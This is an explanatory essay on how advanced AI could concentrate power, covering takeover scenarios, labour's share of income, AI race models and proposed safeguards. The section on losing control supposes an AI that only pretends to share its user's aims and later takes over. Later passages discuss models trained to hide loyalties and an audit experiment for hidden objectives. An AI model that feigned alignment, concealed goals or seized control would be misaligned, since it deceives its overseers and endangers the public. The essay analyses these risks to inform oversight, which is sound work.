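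All this depends on a fast takeoff, as Cotra says, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with a figure of 8%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one company pulls far ahead, and that the chance of company leaders taking control is 30% if that happens and 2.5% otherwise. The overall chance is 20% × 30% + 80% × 2.5%, which is 8%. These inputs are invented, but they show how the same person could consider company takeovers unlikely overall and very worrying in a fast takeoff.

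A recent episode shows how much power the American government still has over AI companies. Gunitsky recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut both off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A single order took a leading developer's best products off the market without force or a court case.

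A company that kept its best model secret would be harder to stop, since officials can't ban something they don't know about. But it would still need electricity, chips and buildings, and the police could still arrest its executives. AI may design a new weapon quickly, but somebody has to manufacture it, and a private arms factory is difficult to hide. The company would be hardest to stop if the government noticed only after its own networks and weapons had come to run on the company's AI, because shutting the company down would then shut down part of the army too.

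Economic growth would be a slower way for a company to gain power. In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson describes how a company might turn a temporary lead into a monopoly. Its better software would let it make more money from each chip, so it could outbid everyone else for most of the world's compute. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. To avoid government intervention, it would fight antitrust cases, warn that interference would damage the economy, and try to make officials dependent on its services. A company has one advantage over a country, because a single management can turn down any deal that would help others copy its technology.

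Even so, the company would have to build more machinery than the rest of the world owns, and do it in full view. Davidson notes that the government would have strong reasons to step in, since factories that can build robots can also build weapons. He thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it strikingly plausible that one could.

The government might take over the company. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the president's staff might then decide what the AI is loyal to. Nationalisation would remove the danger of a corporate takeover but increase the danger of one from inside the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* nevertheless leans towards having a government lead the first project to build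 human-level AI, because corporate governance isn't designed to control political power. A private developer's AI might be loyal to the chief executive, which would make autocracy likely. Even if the AI answered to the company as a whole, the chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't build anything without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, the outcome would have depended on whether it followed Altman's instructions or the board's.

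### Would courts and voters react in time?

Courts, legislatures and protesters have stopped many attempts to seize power. Hadshar, in an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that they would do as well against AI. Checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed. The case against Standard Oil took years, even though the company wasn't trying to take over the courts. An official with a vast AI workforce might change the situation on the ground before a court could hear the first complaint.

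Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections might continue while a handful of people used AI to influence what everyone else read and believed, until they were making all the decisions that mattered. The 80,000 Hours interview mentions a scenario in which an intelligence explosion puts one company's AI far ahead, and the company's executives come to dominate first the United States and then the world.

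In 2024, South Korea's legislators voted to lift martial law less than three hours after the president declared it on television. Institutions can act very quickly when they recognise a threat, and the announcement made this one easy to recognise. A gradual takeover would give people no such moment to respond to, and each step might be legal and even popular. People may still resist. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still takes to the streets, although surveillance may prevent some protests. This doesn't show that protest would succeed against a government that has robot police and doesn't need workers.

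### Losing control to the AI

Someone who replaces people with AI to take power also removes the people who could have stopped the AI. Forethought considers the case where the AI only pretends to share its user's aims. A coup might succeed and the new ruler might govern for a while before the AI took over. Plotters would probably avoid an AI that was obviously unreliable, so the danger comes from one that seems trustworthy.

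Plotters would have a harder time finding this out than ordinary developers. A company can invite outside experts to test its models and keep human staff to supervise them. Plotters can't ask for such help without revealing the plan, and most people who might supervise the AI would oppose what it was doing. The plotters would have to give the AI control of weapons and networks while relying mainly on its own assurances, or on checks by other AI systems that might share the same fault.

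This ought to discourage a cautious person, but anyone who attempts a coup is already risking prison or death, and may have convinced themselves that a rival will attempt one if they wait. A president who automates the army for ordinary military reasons may not see this as a gamble.

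## If no one seizes power, who receives the income?

Most people could end up with very little income even if nobody seizes power and dozens of companies compete to sell AI. Competition lowers the price of AI, which helps its buyers but also makes it cheaper for employers to replace people. Suppose an AI can do the work a human bookkeeper does in an hour with $5 worth of computing. A monopolist might charge $20, and a human bookkeeper could undercut it by charging $19. If competition brought the price down to $5, the bookkeeper would have to work for less than $5 an hour to do the same.

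In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas asks whether AI will turn out more like electricity or social media. Everybody needs electricity, but most of the gains from it went to its users rather than the power companies. Social media platforms kept a much larger share of the gains. Competition among AI developers makes an outcome like electricity more likely, since it moves income from the developers to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. But if those businesses need hardly any workers, most of their income still goes to their owners.

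### Labour's share and capital's share

An economy's income goes to workers as wages or to the owners of capital as profits, interest and rent. Patel puts labour's share at about 60%, and it has changed little since the Industrial Revolution. The split matters because people own very unequal amounts of capital. Among American households, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%.

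A hypothetical country of 100 people produces $10 million a year. Wages take 60% of this, so everyone earns $60,000 in wages. The other $4 million goes to the owners of capital, and ten people own 90% of the capital. Then AI becomes able to do all the work, and output triples to $30 million.

| Situation | Income of each of the ten | Income of each of the other ninety |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $420,000 | $64,000 |
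| Output triples, wages disappear | $2,700,000 | $33,000 |
| Output triples, total wages stay at $6 million | $2,220,000 | $87,000 |
| Output triples, wages disappear, everyone owns an equal share | $300,000 | $300,000 |

If wages disappear and ownership stays the same, the ninety lose about half of their income while the country becomes three times as rich. Output would have to reach $58 million, nearly six times its old level, to restore their original income. These are real incomes, so they already account for cheaper goods. The number of AI companies doesn't affect the calculation.

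### What people could still earn

Wages might not disappear, because compute is scarce too. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any valuable work, given enough compute. Some of this work is a bottleneck, likely including energy production and logistics, and the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it. Growth doesn't depend in this way on supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. As compute becomes abundant, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the compute.

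In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to do everything that human workers do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Compute and people now add to each other instead of multiplying, so extra compute no longer makes workers more productive. Each person earns what it would cost to replace them. If the compute needed to do a nurse's job costs $50,000 a year, the nurse earns $50,000, however rich the owners of compute become. Labour's share of income is

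*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*)

which falls towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo's model assumes perfect competition, so monopoly profits play no part in this result.

Labour's share of income could take years to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower estimate, the brains of four billion workers together perform 4 × 10^25 operations per second. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 2 × 10^22. If AI needs as much computation as a brain, compute would have to grow 2,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. That would take about seven years if compute tripled annually, or eleven years if the higher brain estimate is right.

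Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. In the country of 100 people, this would make the ninety about a third richer than before AI, while the ten became five times as rich. But workers would need land and energy for the zone, and data centre owners might outbid them for both. The result also applies only to total wages, so people could lose much of their pay if AI suddenly took over their last remaining task, while those with skills AI still lacked earned more than ever.

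### Could inequality grow without limit?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, accumulating capital has limited the return on it. A carpenter's third hammer is less useful than the first two, so the return on hammers falls as they accumulate, while carpenters become more valuable. The economist Matthew Rognlie raised a similar objection in 2014, arguing that if the return falls fast enough, capital's share of income shrinks as capital grows. Robots that need no operators would remove this limit, because an additional robot would be useful even without a person to work with it.

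Small differences in saving could then compound for centuries. If one family's fortune grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio between them doubles every 38 years, and after 200 years it is 39 times as large as at the start. In the past, heirs often squandered large fortunes, and entrepreneurs with new ideas built others. In an automated economy, the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody owned, and trusts could stop heirs from spending what they inherited.

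Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They think it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

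Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed the rate at which machines lose value plus the reward savers demand for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers might want another 3%. If the return ever drops below 33%, people stop adding to the stock of capital, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%. The 33% threshold is probably too high, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also lets investors buy better ones for the same money. And an 80% share would still leave income very unequal. The country of 100 people would reach that share if output tripled and total wages stayed the same.

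In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects plenty of paid work to remain in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, therapists and waiters, because customers value having a person involved. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now because, as food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, increasingly services. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Imas concedes that labour's share of income may still shrink.

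Trammell answers in the interview that machines also create new things to buy. A Mongolian in 1400 who tried to imagine extreme wealth might have thought people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and tents, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Most of the wealth may also end up with the people who care least about human services, because they will have reinvested their money in machines.

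Falling prices could help both workers and people with small savings. The world has vastly more transistors than it once did, but spends a declining share of its income on computing, because the value of each transistor has fallen faster than the number of transistors has grown. If robots followed the same pattern, they could do most of the work and still earn a small share of income. Even if they didn't, Trammell expects high returns and falling prices to let people buy a lot with small savings. But about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, so high returns wouldn't help them.

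Taxation is the remaining way to share the income. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, will be almost the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht warns that people would respond by saving less, which would lower wages for as long as wages mattered.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

People who lose their income could also lose political power. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten those in charge. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, better schools would no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence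 curse.

The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. But outcomes vary widely among resource-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who fear a revolt buy people off with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect with advanced AI, because surveillance and drones could make revolts hopeless.

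Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Dependence on resources can't explain the difference. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

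That is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway has always depended on its workers. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs teachers, soldiers and officials, all of whom could strike. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large unearned income, but not whether they can survive when hardly anyone's labour is worth anything, because no oil state has been in that position.

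Kulveit and colleagues think competition alone could push people out of government, without any single breakthrough in AI. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of them expects that as labour's share of income falls, everything else that makes a state depend on its people will weaken at roughly the same time, including elections and the need for human officials and soldiers.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need high pay as a reward for hard work. They also suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might keep some power through their ability to cause damage. The commenter replies that a biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that a government afraid of its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly.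 This objection is strong, and if it holds, Trammell and Patel's case depends mainly on elections.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. People who are losing their jobs but can still vote might well interrupt it. Imas says that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment can transform politics, and that governments may act quickly if it happens suddenly. He worries more about a slow decline. After 1920, American companies took about 20 years to replace their telephone operators, many of whom ended up in worse-paid work. A decline like that might never look like an emergency, even if it eventually affected most occupations.

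### Countries that adopt AI late

Workers in rich democracies can vote for a share of the gains, but people in poor countries such as Mali can't vote on what happens to American profits. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines for their underused workers to operate. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop once machines can run without workers. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and many owners of the resources in poor countries are foreign.

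Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates how much a delay in adopting AI would cost. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder. Its model treats the economy as a set of tasks:

output = (*K* ÷ *f*)^*f* × (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

*K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth speeds up as *f* rises. In the central scenario, rich countries automate every task over 15 years and end up growing at 18% a year. Developing countries follow the same path ten years later. The model covers 25 years, discounts future income at 4% a year, and applies to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200.

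At the end of the 25 years, incomes in these countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the ten-year delay. This is consistent with growth of 18% a year, which makes an economy about five times as large in ten years. People there may still be much richer than today. The present value of the lost income is about $1.2 quadrillion, and adopting AI one year sooner would recover $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. That is much less than a tenth of the total loss because the benefits compound, so cutting the delay from ten years to nine helps less than cutting it from one year to none.

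Low wages are one reason for the delay. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Malawi who earns $2,000. If machine costs halved every three years, employers in Malawi would find such a robot worthwhile about 15 years after those in Seattle. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. They might get chatbots quickly but wait many years for robots.

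The estimate depends heavily on robots being able to do most physical work. If they can't, growth slows much sooner and poor countries can specialise in the work that remains. In an IMF scenario with high adoption, AI adds only about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. A ten-year delay may also be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen points out, in a comment reproduced in the ChatGDP blog version, that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. The countries that did catch up mostly began with low-wage exports, which AI could make uncompetitive. The model's author accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually completes the same path.

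### Middle powers without frontier AI

Countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea have plenty of capital, so they may stay rich, but Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they could lose most of their power. He expects that, by default, countries without frontier models will suffer disruption from AI while receiving little of the money it makes. A few months' delay in getting access to these models matters little if a new product takes two years to reach the market, but it would matter much more if AI greatly sped up design and manufacturing. Europeans might have better goods than ever and still be unable to refuse an American demand for land or a military base.

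Leicht estimates that a group of democracies could build a competitive model for about $500 billion over four years, though he doubts that they will. Even that may be too little, given how much the largest American technology companies already spend on AI. He more modestly suggests that these countries make themselves hard to replace. The Netherlands already has ASML, and South Korea makes much of the memory for AI chips. Even if an AI designs a cure for cancer, somebody has to run the trials and build the factory. But the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more reason it has to develop a domestic one.

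## Is the world safer with one AI leader or with many?

If a hundred organisations had equally powerful AI, everyone's safety would depend on none of them causing a catastrophe. That danger could be smaller if one company or government had by far the best AI, but everyone else would then depend on its competence and good intentions.

### Technologies too dangerous to share

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists found a way to make an atomic bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such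 people today, and no government could get rid of glass and batteries fast enough to stop them.

The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things in secret, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

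An AI that taught anyone to make a lethal virus would resemble the easy bomb, and the customers of two AI companies would be easier to watch than those of two hundred. A weapon that gave victory to whoever attacked first would be a different problem, because governments might use it out of fear of one another. A world authority could forbid its use and send inspectors. Bostrom notes that one superpower could also do this if it were strong enough to impose the rules in an emergency.

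Reducing the number of AI developers would not achieve all this. Bostrom reckons that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from technologies like the easy bomb by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether the destruction would take one such person or thousands. Full protection would require constant surveillance. He describes a necklace with cameras and microphones for everyone on Earth, which would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that a world government that went bad might be impossible to correct. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he regards the hypothesis itself as an open question.

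### Why rivals race

Competition could also make each developer less careful. Suppose two developers compete to build an AI worth 100. Each can be careful or race. A racer always beats a careful rival, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 30% chance if it raced. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses another 100.

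| Choices | Winner gets 100, loser gets 0 | Winner gets 60, loser gets 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 35 each | 35 each |
| One races | Racer 40, careful developer −30 | Racer 12, careful developer −2 |
| Both race | 5 each | 5 each |

If the winner takes all, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers race and expect 5, although they could have had 35. If the loser gets 40, a developer with a careful rival does best by being careful too, so two developers who trust each other can both be careful. Developers who wrongly believe that the winner takes all will also race.

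Making a disaster more harmful only partly removes the incentive to race. If a disaster subtracts 200 points instead of 100, a developer with a careful rival gets 25 points by being careful and 10 by racing. But if the rival races, racing is still better by the same 35 points as before, because a careful developer also suffers from its rival's disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025, calls this the cancellation effect. In Tan's model the first to deploy takes nearly the whole market:

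leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, *V* is its value, *D* is each side's loss from a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deployment. A developer suffers the same loss from a disaster whether it leads or follows, so *D* doesn't affect its choice between the two. If π is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a developer will deploy once *V* reaches 12.5, but it can expect a net gain only if *V* is above 262.5. Raising *D* to 10,000 raises the threshold for a net gain to 2,512.5 and leaves the threshold for deployment unchanged.

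A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If *D* is 1,000 and the developer believes that its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy its AI even if it had no commercial value.

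The cancellation effect holds only if somebody will deploy now regardless. If waiting persuades the rival to wait too, both gain time for safety research, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of choices made before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the loss from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race forever if the risk of shared disaster is low but do not race if it is high.

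### How much a clear lead helps

A leader far enough ahead can afford to slow down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with teams whose skill varies at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its caution. Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If every team knows how skilled the others are, the winner chooses

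caution = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20%. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

caution = μ ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
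|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, especially when skill matters little compared with risk-taking. Information about capabilities raises it too, which *Racing to the precipice* notes is more surprising. Teams that discover they are nearly level abandon almost all caution. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The results may differ because teams in the older model choose their level of caution only once, whereas firms that keep adjusting their speed can respond if they see a rival speeding up.

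A lead large enough to keep the leader from racing may still give the follower a reason to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and racing has an 85% chance of ending safely. If a disaster leaves both players with nothing, a leader with a 90% chance of winning without a race expects at least 0.9. It has no reason to race, because it would expect only 0.85 even if racing guaranteed that it would beat its rival. A follower with a 10% chance of winning without a race expects 1 − 0.9*W*, so racing could be its better option once *W* exceeds about 0.17.

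People too seem to act less safely when they fall behind, at least in a laboratory game (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. However, only the winner can suffer a setback from its unsafe moves. A company might behave differently if it knew it would share in the disaster even if it lost.

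The leader also has to keep its lead. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own AI going wrong. A race also may not produce a cautious leader, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, whoever is most willing to abandon safety may finish first.

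### The case for many

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, thinks that concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues for many competing models, including open-weight ones. Hospitals, banks and power companies need good AI to find and fix their own security flaws, which they might not get under tight central control. Developers could also use one another's AI to check their own. A single leader's mistaken values would affect everyone, but with many models, people could switch away from one whose values were mistaken.

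Naam also argues, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, that tyranny has caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. He expects accidents and malicious use in a world with many AI leaders, but notes that people also misused the printing press and the internet, both of which improved life overall. He would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

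A reader replied to Naam that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Bostrom's urn suggests a similar objection to the argument from history, since people could draw a long run of white and grey balls before they drew a black one. Software favours Naam's argument because defenders can often patch a flaw within days of finding it. A vaccine takes longer to make and distribute, so giving everyone the same AI might help someone who wanted to spread a virus more than it helped hospitals.

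Some researchers plan for a world with many AIs because they no longer expect anyone to prevent it. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the safety researcher known as davidad once designed a scheme for a world that agreed to use AI only safely. He has given up on such an agreement, partly because of China's drive to make its own chips. He now expects many AIs, both rogue and well-behaved, and is developing mathematical proof tools that the well-behaved ones could use.

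### One national project or several?

The United States could merge its leading AI developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Pooling their compute could speed up the work, but extra bureaucracy could slow it down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that such a merger would probably do more harm than good.

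A merger would end the race between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would help much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies down without a merger. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies look for faults in one another's products and publish safety research to seem responsible.

Merging American AI developers into one project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A longer lead would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to try to slow the Americans down. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a longer lead.

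It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract more determined thieves. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no domestic rival to expose its misconduct and no competitor to force it to sell its best AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several separate companies could. Rules could require the project to share its models, but it might ignore those rules once it was powerful enough. A company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

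Supporters of a merger sometimes call it inevitable because training is becoming so expensive, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that the market can still support more than one project if revenue is high enough. They also think the design of the project or projects matters more than the number, since a badly run monopoly and a badly regulated race could both be disastrous.

### What each side has to assume

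The answer may depend most on how much easier attack is than defence. Suppose that each developer has an independent 5% chance of building a hostile AI. With ten developers, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If a single hostile AI can destroy the world before the others react, ten developers are eight times as dangerous as one. If the other AIs can contain it unless more than half of the ten are hostile, the risk falls to about three in a million. But developers use similar methods and train on one another's outputs, so a fault in one AI could easily appear in all of them. If the ten AIs were always either all hostile or all safe, the risk would be 5%, the same as with one developer.

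The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even hurried developers will probably manage it, and the main danger comes from the people who give the AI its orders. If it is hard but possible with another year or two of work, having a leader far enough ahead to wait is very valuable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, roughly holds the second view. Writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen himself is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that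 a higher figure could reverse their conclusion about a merger.

If current methods can't align superintelligence, neither one leader nor many would be safe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, whoever builds it. On that view, concentration is useful only if it makes AI development easier to stop.

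Supporters of a single leader also have to assume that it will be careful while it is ahead and give up power afterwards. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo warns that if there are only a handful of superintelligent systems, their values will effectively control everything, including the armies and the information people see. He wants democratic processes to choose those values. Supporters of many developers don't have to assume as much good behavior, but they need enough developers to be willing and able to stop the worst one. Either choice could be hard to undo, since a dominant leader might refuse to step down, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

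## Which proposals would keep control of AI distributed?

AI might let someone seize power without the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal could once have stopped them. Most proposals for keeping control distributed try to replace that check, for example with AI that refuses illegal orders, a second official who has to approve orders, or a competitor with an equally good model. These safeguards might not survive a fast takeoff, when AI could change more in a month than a court or a board does in a year. They might also create a new danger by giving someone the power to stop everyone else's AI.

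### Rules and audits inside AI companies

Forethought wants developers to train their AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around the company's security or build secret loyalties into other models. Developers set out such rules in a model specification, a document that describes how the AI should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 already forbids them from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks them to.

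But AI can't always tell that it is helping with a power grab. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Plotters could also split their plan into hundreds of requests that each look harmless. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log what people ask for and look for suspicious patterns afterwards. That would be too late with a robot army, which might need to obey only one illegal order. And if two politicians each claimed to be the lawful president, an AI trained to obey the law would still have to work out which one to obey.

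Someone may also have trained a model to pass every test while hiding a loyalty, so Forethought recommends audits that search for hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment it cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could search the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Outside auditors would therefore need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. Companies may not want to show outsiders their most valuable secrets, so as a fallback Forethought suggests an internal team with full access, alongside outside auditors with less.

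Companies could also divide the work, so that one team writes the specification, another turns it into training data and a third trains the model. Several people would review all the code, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal any later tampering. If three people must approve a dangerous change, and each has a 10% chance of going along with a plot, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, but only if they decide independently. A chief executive who can replace them with loyal people removes most of the protection, so Forethought wants these controls to bind even the most senior staff.

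Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but hopes this will be harder if the safeguards impose little burden and people have come to expect them. Some leaders might also consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could deny them.

Refusals built into the AI could work even in a fast takeoff, because they act as quickly as the AI does. But developers have to build them into every new model, and auditors have to keep up. If efficiency doubled every month, by the end of a three-month audit the company's newest model would be eight times as efficient as the one audited. The people who write the AI's specification would also become more powerful, since they would decide whom millions of AI workers obey. Forethought wants companies to publish their specifications, redacted where necessary, and to let independent auditors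 check the redactions.

### Who controls Anthropic?

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to disclose how it divides authority at the top. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
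| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, so the founders' share alone decides those three.

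Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body whose members have no financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms.

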